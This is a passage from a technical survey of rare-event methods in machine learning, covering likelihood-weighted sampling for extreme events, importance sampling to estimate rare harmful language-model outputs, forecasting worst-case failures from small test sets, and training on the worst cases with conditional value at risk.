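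Some of these gains may come from a sign error rather than from the criterion. The 2019 manuscript's formula for Gaussian inputs, which Sapsis used in the linear tests, subtracts a term that it should add. In the test with the nearly irrelevant $x_1$, the printed formula rewards leaving $x_1$ uncertain. With the correct sign, the rule would still put about 65% of its samples on $x_1$, compared with 76% for mean model error.

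Blanchard and Sapsis used Gaussian processes rather than relying on that formula. They ran each test 100 times and measured the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and true output densities. In one test, an oscillator with random forcing and two inputs, extreme outputs came from improbable inputs. The weighted rules did best at all three noise levels. Plain uncertainty sampling spread its simulations evenly over the input space and often chose points on the boundary. A rule that weighted uncertainty by input density alone chose points near the center, where inputs are common, and missed the tail. The frequency-weighted rule in the three-group pool failed in the same way when it gave group C no labels.

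For a model of water flow through a borehole, weighted uncertainty sampling only matched the plain version, although the integrated weighted rule still helped. Blanchard and Sapsis suspect this was because six of the eight inputs were uniformly distributed, so the input density gave little information about which values mattered.

In their third test, the output was the largest burst that a simulated system would produce within a set time. Only a small region of starting states led to bursts. The weighted rules identified this region faster than the others, and they kept their advantage when the researchers added up to 27 irrelevant inputs to the original three. Blanchard and Sapsis acknowledge that irrelevant inputs favor their method, and they expect it to help only when the events of interest are sufficiently rare and extreme.

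In *Discovering and forecasting extreme events via active learning in neural operators* (2022), Pickering, Guth and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks that take a whole function as input, such as the profile of a wave. They trained two networks from different random starting weights and used the disagreement between their predictions as the variance. Larger ensembles gave more consistent results but did worse on average.

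One of their tests simulated an epidemic in a population of 100 million, with a randomly varying infection rate described by two inputs. The output was the number of people infected after 45 days. The program started with three simulations and chose the rest by weighted uncertainty. By iteration 50, the error in the output density was below 0.001 on the researchers' normalized scale, but the program had left one region with very high infections unexplored because the inputs that led there were so improbable. Leaving it unexplored makes sense for estimating a distribution, but whether it makes sense for preventing harm depends on how bad those outbreaks would be.

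In a rogue-wave test with 20 inputs, the weighted rule recovered the output density, while plain uncertainty sampling and evenly spread samples did badly and got worse with more data. Pickering and colleagues say that their approach cut the number of samples from 10 million to about 100, but the 20-input test used up to 5,000. Computing an accurate true density for that test would have required more than 10 million simulations, which was too many to run, so they compared predictions with simulations at 100,000 test points. In a third test, with ten inputs, the weighted rule learned the distribution of stresses on a ship's hull faster than evenly spread samples did.

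### Choosing from data that already exist

Most of these programs could request any simulation. *What are the most informative data points for predicting extreme events?* (Champenois and Sapsis, 2025) applies the weight to a large dataset whose labels are already known, which is closer to choosing training data for a language model. The program starts with a small random sample and runs the usual selection loop, using weighted uncertainty as the score. To evaluate the result, the paper compares the predicted and true output densities on a logarithmic scale, with random selection as a baseline.

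One application was a model that corrects the output of a coarse climate simulation and takes tens of thousands of input values per example. The model reproduced the statistics of extreme events most accurately when it was trained on examples selected by the weighted rule, which were only a fraction of the dataset.

Champenois and Sapsis compute the weight from the model's predicted output, even though the labels are known. If the model predicts mild weather for a day with a recorded heat wave, the example gets the weight of a mild day. Weighting by the density of the recorded output instead might catch such errors, though it would also favor faulty measurements.

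### Extremes that the surrogate does not predict

The same weakness is more serious when nobody has recorded the output. Suppose the table's rare sea state with an ordinary predicted wave actually produces a huge one. Its weight is 0.005, but a correct prediction would have given it 5. Plain uncertainty sampling would have ranked it level with the other sea states of equal variance, so using this weight can be worse than using no weight when the surrogate doesn't predict an extreme.

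*A generalized likelihood-weighted optimal sampling algorithm for rare-event probability quantification* (Gong and Pan, 2023) makes this criticism and another one. If there is one input and the output always rises with it, the weight is the slope of the curve. For the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$, the slope is 0.25 in the middle, at $x = 0$, and about 0.018 near the top, at $x = 4$. Even with a perfect surrogate, the rule would give $x = 0$ about 14 times the weight of $x = 4$.

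They trace both problems to the derivation. The upper bound that leads to the ratio of densities is only one of many possible bounds, and the derivation assumes that the surrogate is already close to the truth. Their version has two adjustable numbers, $t$ and $k$:

$$\sigma^2(x) \left[ \frac{p_x(x)}{p_0(\hat y)^t} + \frac{p_x(x)}{p_{+k}(\hat y + k\sigma)^t} + \frac{p_x(x)}{p_{-k}(\hat y - k\sigma)^t} \right]$$

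Here $\hat y$ and $\sigma$ are the prediction and its standard deviation at $x$, and $p_{+k}$ and $p_{-k}$ are the output densities after shifting every prediction up or down by $k$ of its own standard deviations. A value of $t$ above 1 puts more emphasis on rare outputs. The shifted terms give more weight to an input whose output might be extreme, even if its prediction is ordinary.

| Test | Helpful setting | Error compared with the original weight |
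|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | $t$ from 1.2 to 1.6 | about a third |
| Epidemic | $t$ from 1.2 to 1.6 | about a third |
| Random surfaces, two inputs | $k = 3$ | about a hundredth |
| Random surfaces, three inputs | $k = 3$ | about a tenth |
| Rolling of a ship | $k = 3$ | about a third |

The random surfaces had several separate peaks, and each result for them is an average over 4,000 runs. On one surface, the original rule had not found the highest peak after 146 chosen samples, while the new rule found it within 60. Gong and Pan could identify the best settings only by testing them on functions whose true outputs they knew. The shifted terms also depend on $\sigma$, so they can't help where the surrogate is wrong but its $\sigma$ is small.

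Researchers in Sapsis's group disagree about how much the starting data matter. Pickering and colleagues found similar errors in the 20-input wave test whether or not the first samples contained extremes, and they list this among their method's main advantages. But Chang and Sapsis (2025) write in *Extreme Event Aware ($\eta$-) Learning* that active learning implicitly assumes the data contain at least a few extreme events, and otherwise explores at random until it finds one. The wave test shows that a search can succeed without extremes in the starting data, at least in one system where the program could simulate any input it chose. Pickering and colleagues caution that their results are empirical and lack robust guarantees.

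Chang and Sapsis also consider random samples too small to contain any extremes. They prove that a model that fits the ordinary region well but the missing extremes badly must also mispredict the output distribution, by an amount that depends on its error in the extreme region.

Their own method trains the model to match both the data and a given output distribution. That distribution can come from theory, from unlabeled data or from an assumption about the tail. They applied the method to five problems whose training data contained no extremes. It can generate plausible extremes that nobody has observed, but only if somebody already knows or assumes roughly how common extremes are.

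### Unusual outputs and harmful ones

The likelihood weight favors unusual outputs, whether or not they are harmful. Blanchard and Sapsis (2020), in *Bayesian Optimization with Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling*, point out that it doesn't distinguish extremely low outputs from extremely high ones. An exceptionally calm sea gets as much extra weight as an equally improbable storm. To target only low values, they add the predicted output to the score, but someone still has to decide which extreme is dangerous.

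The best rule changes again if the aim is to estimate how often the output exceeds a fixed safety limit. In this estimate, a wave just above the limit and one twice as high each count as one failure. *Optimal criteria and their asymptotic form for data selection* (2021) shows that the best simulations for this aim mainly reduce the error at inputs whose predicted output is close to the limit. This resembles uncertainty sampling near the boundary between two classes.

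Weighting by rarity can also give dangerous outputs less emphasis as they become more common. If a fault made these outputs ten times as common, their density would rise tenfold and each input that leads to them would get a tenth of the weight. The expected harm would have risen, so a weight based on harm would not fall.

All of these methods also need a single number as the output and a way to obtain it for each input the rule selects. A ship simulation returns a stress in known units. A chatbot's response has no such number until somebody scores it, and few developers could specify a probability density for the prompts it will receive. A developer could use a harm score from people or another model as the output. The rule would then favor prompts with unusual predicted scores, so a coded request for a poison would still get little weight if the surrogate predicted a harmless answer.

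## Importance sampling of rare harmful outputs

The likelihood weight used for extreme events resembles a quantity in importance sampling, an older technique for estimating how often rare events happen. Importance sampling draws samples from a proposal distribution under which the events are more common, then reweights the samples to estimate quantities under the original distribution. For a language model, the rare event might be a harmful answer it gives to a certain query once in 10,000 tries.

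### The estimator and its best proposal

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to a fixed query, and let $h(y) \ge 0$ be the harm that the answer does. The expected harm is $\mu = \sum_y p(y)\,h(y)$. Multiplying and dividing each term by the proposal's probability $q(y)$ gives

$$\mu = \sum_y q(y)\, \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\, h(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[w(y)\,h(y)\right], \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

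A developer can therefore draw $k$ answers from the proposal $q$ and average $w(y)\,h(y)$ over them. If the proposal gives some answer 1,000 times as often as the model does, each draw of that answer has a weight $w(y)$ of 1/1,000. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer the model can.

The choice of proposal only affects the variance of the estimate, which is

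$$\frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_y \frac{p(y)^2\, h(y)^2}{q(y)} - \mu^2\right)$$

The sum is the mean of $(wh)^2$ under the proposal, and the mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean, which is $\mu^2$. The two are equal only if $w(y)\,h(y)$ is the same for every answer drawn, and this requires

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\, h(y)}{\mu}$$

With this proposal, a single sample would give the exact expected harm. Nobody can use it directly, because the formula contains the unknown $\mu$, but it shows what a practical proposal should approximate.

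If $h$ is graded by severity, the best proposal samples each kind of failure in proportion to its share of expected harm. In the earlier model with two kinds of failure, formatting slips were 1,000 times as common as dangerous instructions, but each did only a ten-thousandth as much harm. The best proposal would therefore sample dangerous instructions 91% of the time. If $h$ records only whether a failure happened, that falls to 0.1%, which is their share of all failures.

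Estimating expected harm with a standard error of 10% would take about 8.3 million samples from the model itself, about 83,000 from the best yes-or-no proposal, and one from the best graded proposal.

### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

To build a proposal, a developer needs to know roughly where the failures are. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) got this information from weaker versions of the agent they wanted to test. One of their two agents drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body that had to stay standing.

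A typical fully trained humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and its whole training had taken only 300,000 episodes. These falls were far too few to learn from. Agents fail more often earlier in training, so the researchers trained a network on those earlier failures to predict which starting situations were dangerous. They then tested the final agent mainly on situations the network rated as risky.

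| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided tests | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, guided tests | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. In the last two rows, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The savings are much smaller in those rows because a search can stop after finding one failure, while an estimate has to account for all of them.

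In these tests the proposal chooses only the starting situation $x$, and whether the agent then fails is still partly random. If it fails with probability $f(x)$, the lowest-variance proposal is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. The same calculation with a severity $s(x)$ for each failure gives

$$q^*(x) \propto p(x)\, s(x)\, \sqrt{f(x)}$$

For equally common situations, the number of tests should be proportional to the severity of the failure times the square root of its probability. Suppose the agent always fails in one situation and does 1 unit of harm, while in another, equally common situation it fails once in 10,000 times and does 100 units. Both should get the same number of tests, although the second contributes only a hundredth as much expected harm. A situation in which the agent always fails needs few tests because the outcome never varies.

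The method relies on the assumption that strong agents fail in ways related to the failures of weak ones, which may not hold. A simpler alternative, rerunning every starting situation that had caused a failure in training, missed the remaining failures of one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle all of those situations but still fell in others. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

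### Asking a language model 10,000 times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to harmful answers. The researchers first measured how much a standard test misses. They gave five models 313 harmful queries, with no tricks to get around the models' safeguards, and compared a single answer (made by always choosing the likeliest next token) with 10,000 randomly sampled ones. The table shows the share of queries that drew at least one harmful answer:

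| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per query changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more queries after 1,000 samples each.

Some of the increase could come from errors by the judge, a language model that scored the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, evenly across queries, 63% of queries would seem to have received a harmful answer. But if the judge errs equally often on every model, the result for Olmo implies an error rate of at most about one in 50,000, which would account for at most 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

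As the proposal, the researchers used a blend of each model and an altered copy that gives harmful answers more readily. Blending kept the proposal from drifting too far from the original model, and they used a tenth of the queries to find the blend with the lowest variance. Estimates from 1,000 samples per query generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Across all the tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and invented facts, and it helped most where the behavior was rarest.

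Direct sampling can't check the lowest estimates. The comparison leaves out queries for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are that low, including one of about five in a trillion.

The experiments also don't use the graded form of the best proposal. The judge scores answers on a five-level scale, but the researchers count any answer that scores at least 0.75 out of 1 as harmful and ignore differences above that. Using the full scale wouldn't account for severity either, because the judge grades how fully an answer helps with the request. A complete answer to a request for insults can score as high as a complete answer to a request for a bomb. To estimate expected harm, a developer would also need a measure of severity for each request.

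Rewording a query can greatly change its estimated risk. The researchers had another language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of nearly every query. For one query, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. A test that uses only one wording of each query can therefore miss a failure no matter how many answers it samples.

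### Weights that hide what the proposal missed

The weight of a whole answer is the product of the weights of its tokens, so small differences compound. If the original model gives each token of an answer a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the answer's weight is about 130 after 100 tokens. A few answers can then dominate the estimate, a problem known as weight degeneracy. If 999 answers have weight 1 and one has weight 1,000, that one answer makes up about half of the total weight, and by a standard measure the 1,000 samples are equivalent to about four equally weighted ones.

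Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of an estimated failure probability into two parts:

$$\frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's true failure probability, $N$ is the number of samples, and $r$ is how often the proposal fails. $\chi^2$ measures how much the mix of failures under the proposal differs from the mix under the original model. Raising $r$ reduces the first part, but it can increase $\chi^2$ if the proposal concentrates on a few easy ways to fail.

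An invented example shows why this is hard to notice. A model fails in two ways, each with a probability of 5 in 100,000. The proposal produces the first failure half of the time and the second only once in a million samples. In 99.9% of runs with 1,000 samples, the second failure never appears. All the observed failures then have the same small weight, so the estimate looks very precise, but it is only half of the true value. In the remaining runs, the second failure appears with a weight of 50 and makes the estimate about 500 times too high. These rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates, so the estimate is correct on average over all runs.

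If the second kind of failure did 1,000 times as much harm as the first, a typical run would miss 99.9% of the expected harm. A proposal that can't produce the second kind would miss it no matter how many samples were drawn.

Drawing a tenth of the answers from the original model would cap every weight at 10, but this would only partly solve the problem. The second kind of failure would still appear in only about one run in 170, and when it did, the estimate would be about 85 times too high. Yang and colleagues warn that we can't use the weights in a sample to verify that the proposal covers failures missing from that sample.

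One importance sampling method trains a copy of the model to fail more often while penalizing it for departing from the original. Training is guided by a stand-in score rather than examples of the failure, which may be impossible to collect when the failure is very rare. For an agent that gains permissions it shouldn't have and then deletes data, the score might reward any deletion command. A score that is too broad wastes samples on harmless deletions. If it is too narrow, some kinds of failure get very few samples, and the penalty can't correct this.

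The tests covered more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in two models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Each event, such as the appearance of a particular token, had a true probability that could be established independently. In one group of events with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the computation used to train the proposal. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of runs on the smaller model typically gave estimates for such events within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion failure, but the tests didn't cover harmful behavior in large models.

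### Inverse weights restore the average objective

It is tempting to use the same trick for training, by drawing severe cases more often and correcting with the weights. If $\ell(x)$ is the loss on a training example, the average update under the proposal is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\nabla \ell(x)\right] = \sum_x p(x)\, \nabla \ell(x)$$

The importance weights cancel the effect of the proposal distribution, so training still minimizes the ordinary average loss. In the three-group pool, group C made up 0.1% of the prompts and had a severity of 1,000. Suppose a developer draws half of the training examples from C and applies the weights. Each prompt from C gets a weight of 0.002, so the roughly 500 prompts from C in a batch of 1,000 together count as much as one unweighted prompt.

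The updates do become less noisy. With ordinary sampling, 37% of batches would contain no examples from C, whereas now every batch contains some. This can help a short training run that might otherwise miss C. But if the model has to trade errors on C against errors on A, the compromise with the lowest loss is the same as with ordinary sampling, and C's severity doesn't affect it.

Severe cases count for more only if the developer changes the objective. One way is to leave out the importance weights. Each prompt from C would then count about 1,000 times as much as any other prompt, but this matches its severity only because the developer happened to draw half of the examples from C. A more transparent way is to minimize $\sum_x p(x)\,s(x)\,\ell(x)$, where $s$ is a severity weight, and to use importance sampling only to reduce the noise. The lowest-variance proposal is then proportional to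 $p(x)\,s(x)\,\lVert\nabla\ell(x)\rVert$, the product of frequency, severity and gradient length. The importance weights cancel the effect of the proposal but leave $s$ in the objective.

### Training down the outputs that a proposal finds

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier work on rare events in reinforcement learning used proposal distributions to estimate the standard objective with less variance, whereas their method, RePULSe, changes the objective. As ordinary reinforcement learning succeeds, the model produces fewer bad outputs to correct, so RePULSe trains a second model to produce them and lowers the first model's probability of giving them.

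The bad outputs should follow the distribution

$$\sigma(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{-\beta r(y)}$$

where $p$ is the model in training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly low rewards stand out. Outputs are common under $\sigma$ if they have a low reward and the model might actually give them. The second model only approximates $\sigma$, so importance weights correct its samples toward $\sigma$ instead of back to $p$. Each training step combines an ordinary update, which raises the average reward, with one that lowers the probability of the samples from $\sigma$.

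If the reward reflects severity, this method gives severe failures much more emphasis. At $\beta = 5$, an output with a reward one point lower gets about 150 times as much extra weight. The best values of $\beta$ were usually between 5 and 30, depending on the scale of the reward. But reward models learn from preferences, and the size of a preference doesn't measure harm, as with the fatal dose and the spelling mistake.

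The researchers compared RePULSe with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE. They also tested REINFORCE with extra penalties for low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that looked for bad outputs among the main model's own samples. In a small test with one prompt and outputs of two tokens, they could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. The standard algorithms reduced this probability quickly and then nearly stopped. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

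Two larger tests used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and 20,000 training prompts, some of them adversarial. The smaller model wrote up to 20 tokens per answer and the larger one up to 100. An output counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold chosen so that most outputs below it were clearly unacceptable. Bad outputs made up about 0.01% of the smaller model's outputs and 0.3% of the larger model's. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the share of bad outputs in both tests, though for the smaller model only where that share was already low. It did so with half as many updates to the main model, because it uses the other half of its samples for the proposal.

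This advantage depended on training for long enough. When the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe performed much worse than standard methods given twice as many updates. The same reward model guided the training and scored the results, so the tests can't detect harmful outputs that it rates highly. On ordinary prompts, the proposal tended to produce nonsense instead of anything dangerous.

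An earlier version of the method failed because it applied an ordinary reinforcement learning update to the bad outputs, comparing each reward with their average. This raised the probability of outputs that were bad but better than average, and the model soon learned to give them. The same thing would happen in the GRPO example where an ordinary mistake shares a group with a lethal answer. Lowering the probability of every output sampled from the proposal avoided the problem.

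Coverage matters here too, because the update can directly lower the probability of only the failures that the proposal finds. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained the proposal to cover many kinds of bad output instead of concentrating on one. They expect training the proposal to be harder with well-trained models, whose failures may be too rare for it to learn much from. A capable proposal would also be dangerous if somebody stole or released it, because it is designed to produce bad outputs.

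### Rare prompts and graded failures

So far the prompt has been fixed and the answer random, but a failure may also depend on a rare prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimates how often prompts lead to very long answers or endless repetition, which waste computing time. Its method, RareTrap, estimates the frequency of these failures through a series of milder events and does not need importance weights.

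For example, one setting of Claude Sonnet 4.6 was first given 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. The program then varied the prompts behind those answers, keeping only variations whose answers also reached 878 tokens. The longest tenth of this new set reached 1,719 tokens, and the next step reached 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of the answers reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is the product of these shares:

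$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 0.000335$$

This took 3,700 answers. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one answer of that length.

The search works because length is a graded measure, so it can move from long answers to even longer ones. Many dangerous failures lack a graded signal like this. Yang and colleagues make this point about an agent that deletes important data, since a record of whether it did so doesn't show which harmless runs came close.

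The probabilities also depend heavily on how the prompts are generated. RareTrap builds them from random points in another language model's token space, and changing that model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The researchers describe their results as controlled reference measures, not as rates to expect in deployment. They checked four of the estimates against direct sampling, and all four agreed with it.

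### Forecasting failures from a small test set

Importance sampling requires a developer to produce many failures during testing. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, note that this may be unacceptable if the failures cause real harm. They study an alternative, from the 2025 paper *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, that predicts the worst failures in deployment from the highest risk scores in a small test set.

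The risk score of a prompt can be the probability of a bad output, transformed to spread out the high values. The method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score $\tau$ falls in a straight line:

$$\log S(\tau) \approx a\tau + b$$

If one prompt in 100 scores above 2 and one in 1,000 scores above 3, the line predicts that one in 10,000 will score above 4. To forecast the worst of $n$ prompts, the developer fits the line to roughly the ten highest scores and finds the score $\tau$ at which $S(\tau)$ equals $1/n$.

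Schwarzer and Niekum prove that if the straight line fits well, the forecast tends to be slightly too high, which is safer than being too low. But if a separate kind of failure is too rare to appear in the test set and common enough to appear in deployment, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

They built two tasks with this property. In one, an agent crossed a small grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. A test set contained 0.15 such layouts on average, so about 86% of test sets would contain none. A deployment set contained about three. In the other task, a language model had to keep a password secret. For one password, the forecast chance that the worst prompt would make the model reveal it was 35%, but the true chance was 93%.

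Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast is accurate. When they did this without restrictions, the model became more predictable by becoming worse. The forecast for the same password was then 97.8% and the true figure was 98.3%. The full method therefore blocks updates that would raise the risk on any prompt. In the main password experiment, it reduced the squared forecast error on the worst prompt by a factor of about 60 and almost eliminated leaks. In the grid task, it reduced the error by a factor of 14 and cut the agent's worst shortfall by more than two thirds. The training data contained the same kinds of rare prompts and layouts as the test, so the experiments don't show whether the method would help with kinds of failure nobody has found.

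*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also makes forecasts, using its importance-sampling estimates as the risk scores. If a share $F$ of queries has a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F^n$. When 0.1% of queries exceed it, the chance is 63% for 1,000 queries. The forecasts were accurate on held-out paraphrases. But the researchers split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every original query had versions in both sets, and the set used for forecasting was unlikely to lack a whole kind of failure that appeared in the test set.

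Both kinds of forecast predict how likely a bad output is, but not how much harm it would do. Schwarzer and Niekum expect that the economic cost of failures may have a heavier tail than the scores they studied, with extreme values more common than a straight line implies. A line fitted to the costs in a small test set would then be more likely to underestimate the largest cost.

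## Training on the worst cases with conditional value at risk

RePULSe gave bad outputs more influence by adding a second kind of update to ordinary training. A more established approach is to minimize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases, instead of the average loss over all cases. Investors also use CVaR to choose portfolios.

If $L$ is the loss on a random case and $\alpha$ is the chosen fraction,

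$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[L \mid L \ge \ell_\alpha\right]$$

where $\ell_\alpha$ is the threshold that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest. If several cases tie at the threshold, only enough of them count to make up the fraction.

Suppose that one of 10,000 cases has a loss of 1,000 and every other case has a loss of 1:

| Measure | Value | Share that comes from the severe case |
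|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.10 | 9% |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10.99 | 91% |
| CVaR, worst 0.01% | 1,000 | 100% |

If these losses measured harm, the mean would be the expected harm per case, so it would already account for severity. CVaR adds risk aversion. A developer who minimized CVaR over the worst 0.01% would ignore 91% of the expected harm. This might be reasonable if one catastrophe is worse than many small harms that add up to the same total, but that is a further value judgment.

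For training, it helps to write CVaR as the solution of a minimization problem:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\, L - t)\right] \right\}$$

The best $t$ is the threshold, which is 1 in the example with $\alpha = 1\%$. Only the severe case exceeds it, by 999, so the average excess is 0.0999. Dividing by 0.01 and adding 1 gives 10.99 again. A program can therefore adjust $t$ and the model together, without sorting all the cases after every update.

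### Random batches rarely reach the tail

Models usually train on small random batches. A batch of 100 would contain the severe case about 1% of the time. In the other batches, no loss exceeds the threshold, so the model learns nothing from them. When the severe case appears, the formula multiplies its gradient by $1/\alpha$, which is 100.

Pieraccini and Vanzan (2025), in *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization*, calculate how noisy this makes training. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on a case, each sampled case contributes about $g/\alpha$ if it is in the tail and nothing otherwise. The variance of one contribution is therefore roughly

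$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g \rVert^2 \mid \text{tail}\right] - \left\lVert \mathbb{E}\left[g \mid \text{tail}\right] \right\rVert^2$$

Suppose every case in the tail had the same gradient, with length 1. One case from the tail would then give the right update. But the variance would still be 99 for the worst 1% and 9,999 for the worst 0.01%, only because most samples miss the tail.

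Their remedy is importance sampling. A fast approximate model, with a known bound on its error, rules out inputs that can't be in the tail, and the slower full simulation runs only on the rest. As usual, the importance weights cancel the effect of the proposal distribution, which here restores the CVaR objective. In tests on removing heat from a material with uncertain conductivity, the method took about a fifth of the usual computing time on one problem. On a harder problem, where the largest losses came from a very small region of the input space, it took 40 to 84% of the usual time.

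This remedy is hard to transfer to language models. A developer could screen prompts with a harm classifier that takes little compute, but without a bound on its error, the classifier could discard prompts whose harm it underestimates.

### A game between a learner and a sampler

Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, start from another way of writing CVaR. For $N$ training examples with losses $L_i$, and $k = \alpha N$,

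$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_q \sum_i q_i L_i \quad \text{with} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{k}, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1$$

The maximum is reached when the probability is split equally among the $k$ worst examples. Training can then be treated as a game between a learner, which changes the model to reduce the loss on the examples it receives, and a sampler, which changes the probabilities $q$ to increase that loss.

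In each round, the sampler draws an example, the learner takes an ordinary training step on it, and the sampler multiplies the example's weight by $e^{\eta L_i/q_i}$, where $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. Dividing by $q_i$ compensates for some examples being drawn less often. The learner does not apply importance weights, so the sampling changes the objective.

With 10,000 cases and $\alpha = 1\%$, the sampler can raise the probability of the severe case from one in 10,000 to one in 100. A batch of 100 would then contain it about 63% of the time. But the sampler must draw a case to measure its loss. Because it starts with equal probabilities, it may need around 10,000 draws to find the severe case.

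The sampler effectively searches for the worst set of $k$ examples, and 10,000 cases contain more than $10^{241}$ sets of 100. Curi and colleagues avoid storing a weight for every set by using a determinantal point process, which gives a set $I$ a probability proportional to the determinant of a matrix $K_I$ for that set. Their matrix is diagonal, so its determinant is the product of the examples' weights, and the program stores only one weight per example. The time for each draw grows with $\log N$.

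Log-determinant selection of comparisons spreads labels across different directions, because overlap between examples makes the determinant smaller. The matrix here is diagonal, so it has no entries for overlap, and its determinant favors sets of examples with high losses even if they are near-copies. What a determinant-based selection rule neglects therefore depends on what goes into the matrix.

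### What happened to average accuracy

Curi and colleagues tested the method on six regression datasets, eight small classification datasets and three image collections. They compared it with ordinary training and with the minimization formula applied to random batches. The table shows the results for detecting spam and for CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Spam: accuracy | Spam: average loss | Spam: CVaR | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: average loss | CIFAR-10: CVaR |
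|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 92% | 0.23 | 5.23 | 94% | 0.24 | 2.49 |
| CVaR, adaptive sampling | 90% | 0.49 | 1.04 | 94% | 0.25 | 2.36 |
| CVaR, random batches | 81% | 0.49 | 1.15 | 59% | 1.32 | 2.02 |

On the eight small classification datasets, where CVaR covered the worst 1%, adaptive sampling reduced CVaR on all eight, and its accuracy stayed within three percentage points of ordinary training's. However, the average loss rose on seven of them. On the images, accuracy did not fall, but the reductions in CVaR were modest.

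Lower confidence probably explains much of this. A model that gives two labels 50% each has a log loss of 0.69 on every case, so its CVaR is also 0.69, even though it can't tell the labels apart. On one dataset, training on random batches produced almost this result, with an average loss of 0.69 and a CVaR of 0.70. Adaptive sampling kept the predictions useful, but its higher average losses suggest that it also made them less confident.

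The method helped more when a class was scarce in training. Curi and colleagues removed examples until one class made up only 10% of the training data, and left the test data unchanged. Adaptive sampling was more accurate than ordinary training on seven of the eight datasets and tied on the other. On one dataset, its accuracy was 84%, compared with 50% for ordinary training. A rare class can benefit from CVaR if the model has high losses on it. However, a class that makes up 10% of the data is far more common than the failures a safety developer worries about.

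Narrower tails also require much more data. Curi and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the CVaR measured on the training data and the true CVaR, and this bound is proportional to $1/(\alpha\sqrt{N})$. A tail ten times narrower therefore requires 100 times as many examples for the same guarantee. The theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1, so the error can't exceed 1 anyway. With 10,000 examples and $\alpha = 1\%$, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

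### When the worst outcomes are all equally bad

In reinforcement learning, where higher returns are better, CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction of attempts. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe how training on it can stall. After $n$ attempts with returns $R_i$, the standard update is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i:\, R_i \le \hat{q}} (R_i - \hat{q})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

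where $\hat{q}$ is the return at the edge of the tail and $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the probability that the policy takes the actions in attempt $i$. With 20 attempts and a 10% tail, only two attempts count. The other 18 include all the successes, so the agent can't learn from what went well. And if both attempts in the tail have the same return, $R_i - \hat{q}$ is zero and the update vanishes.

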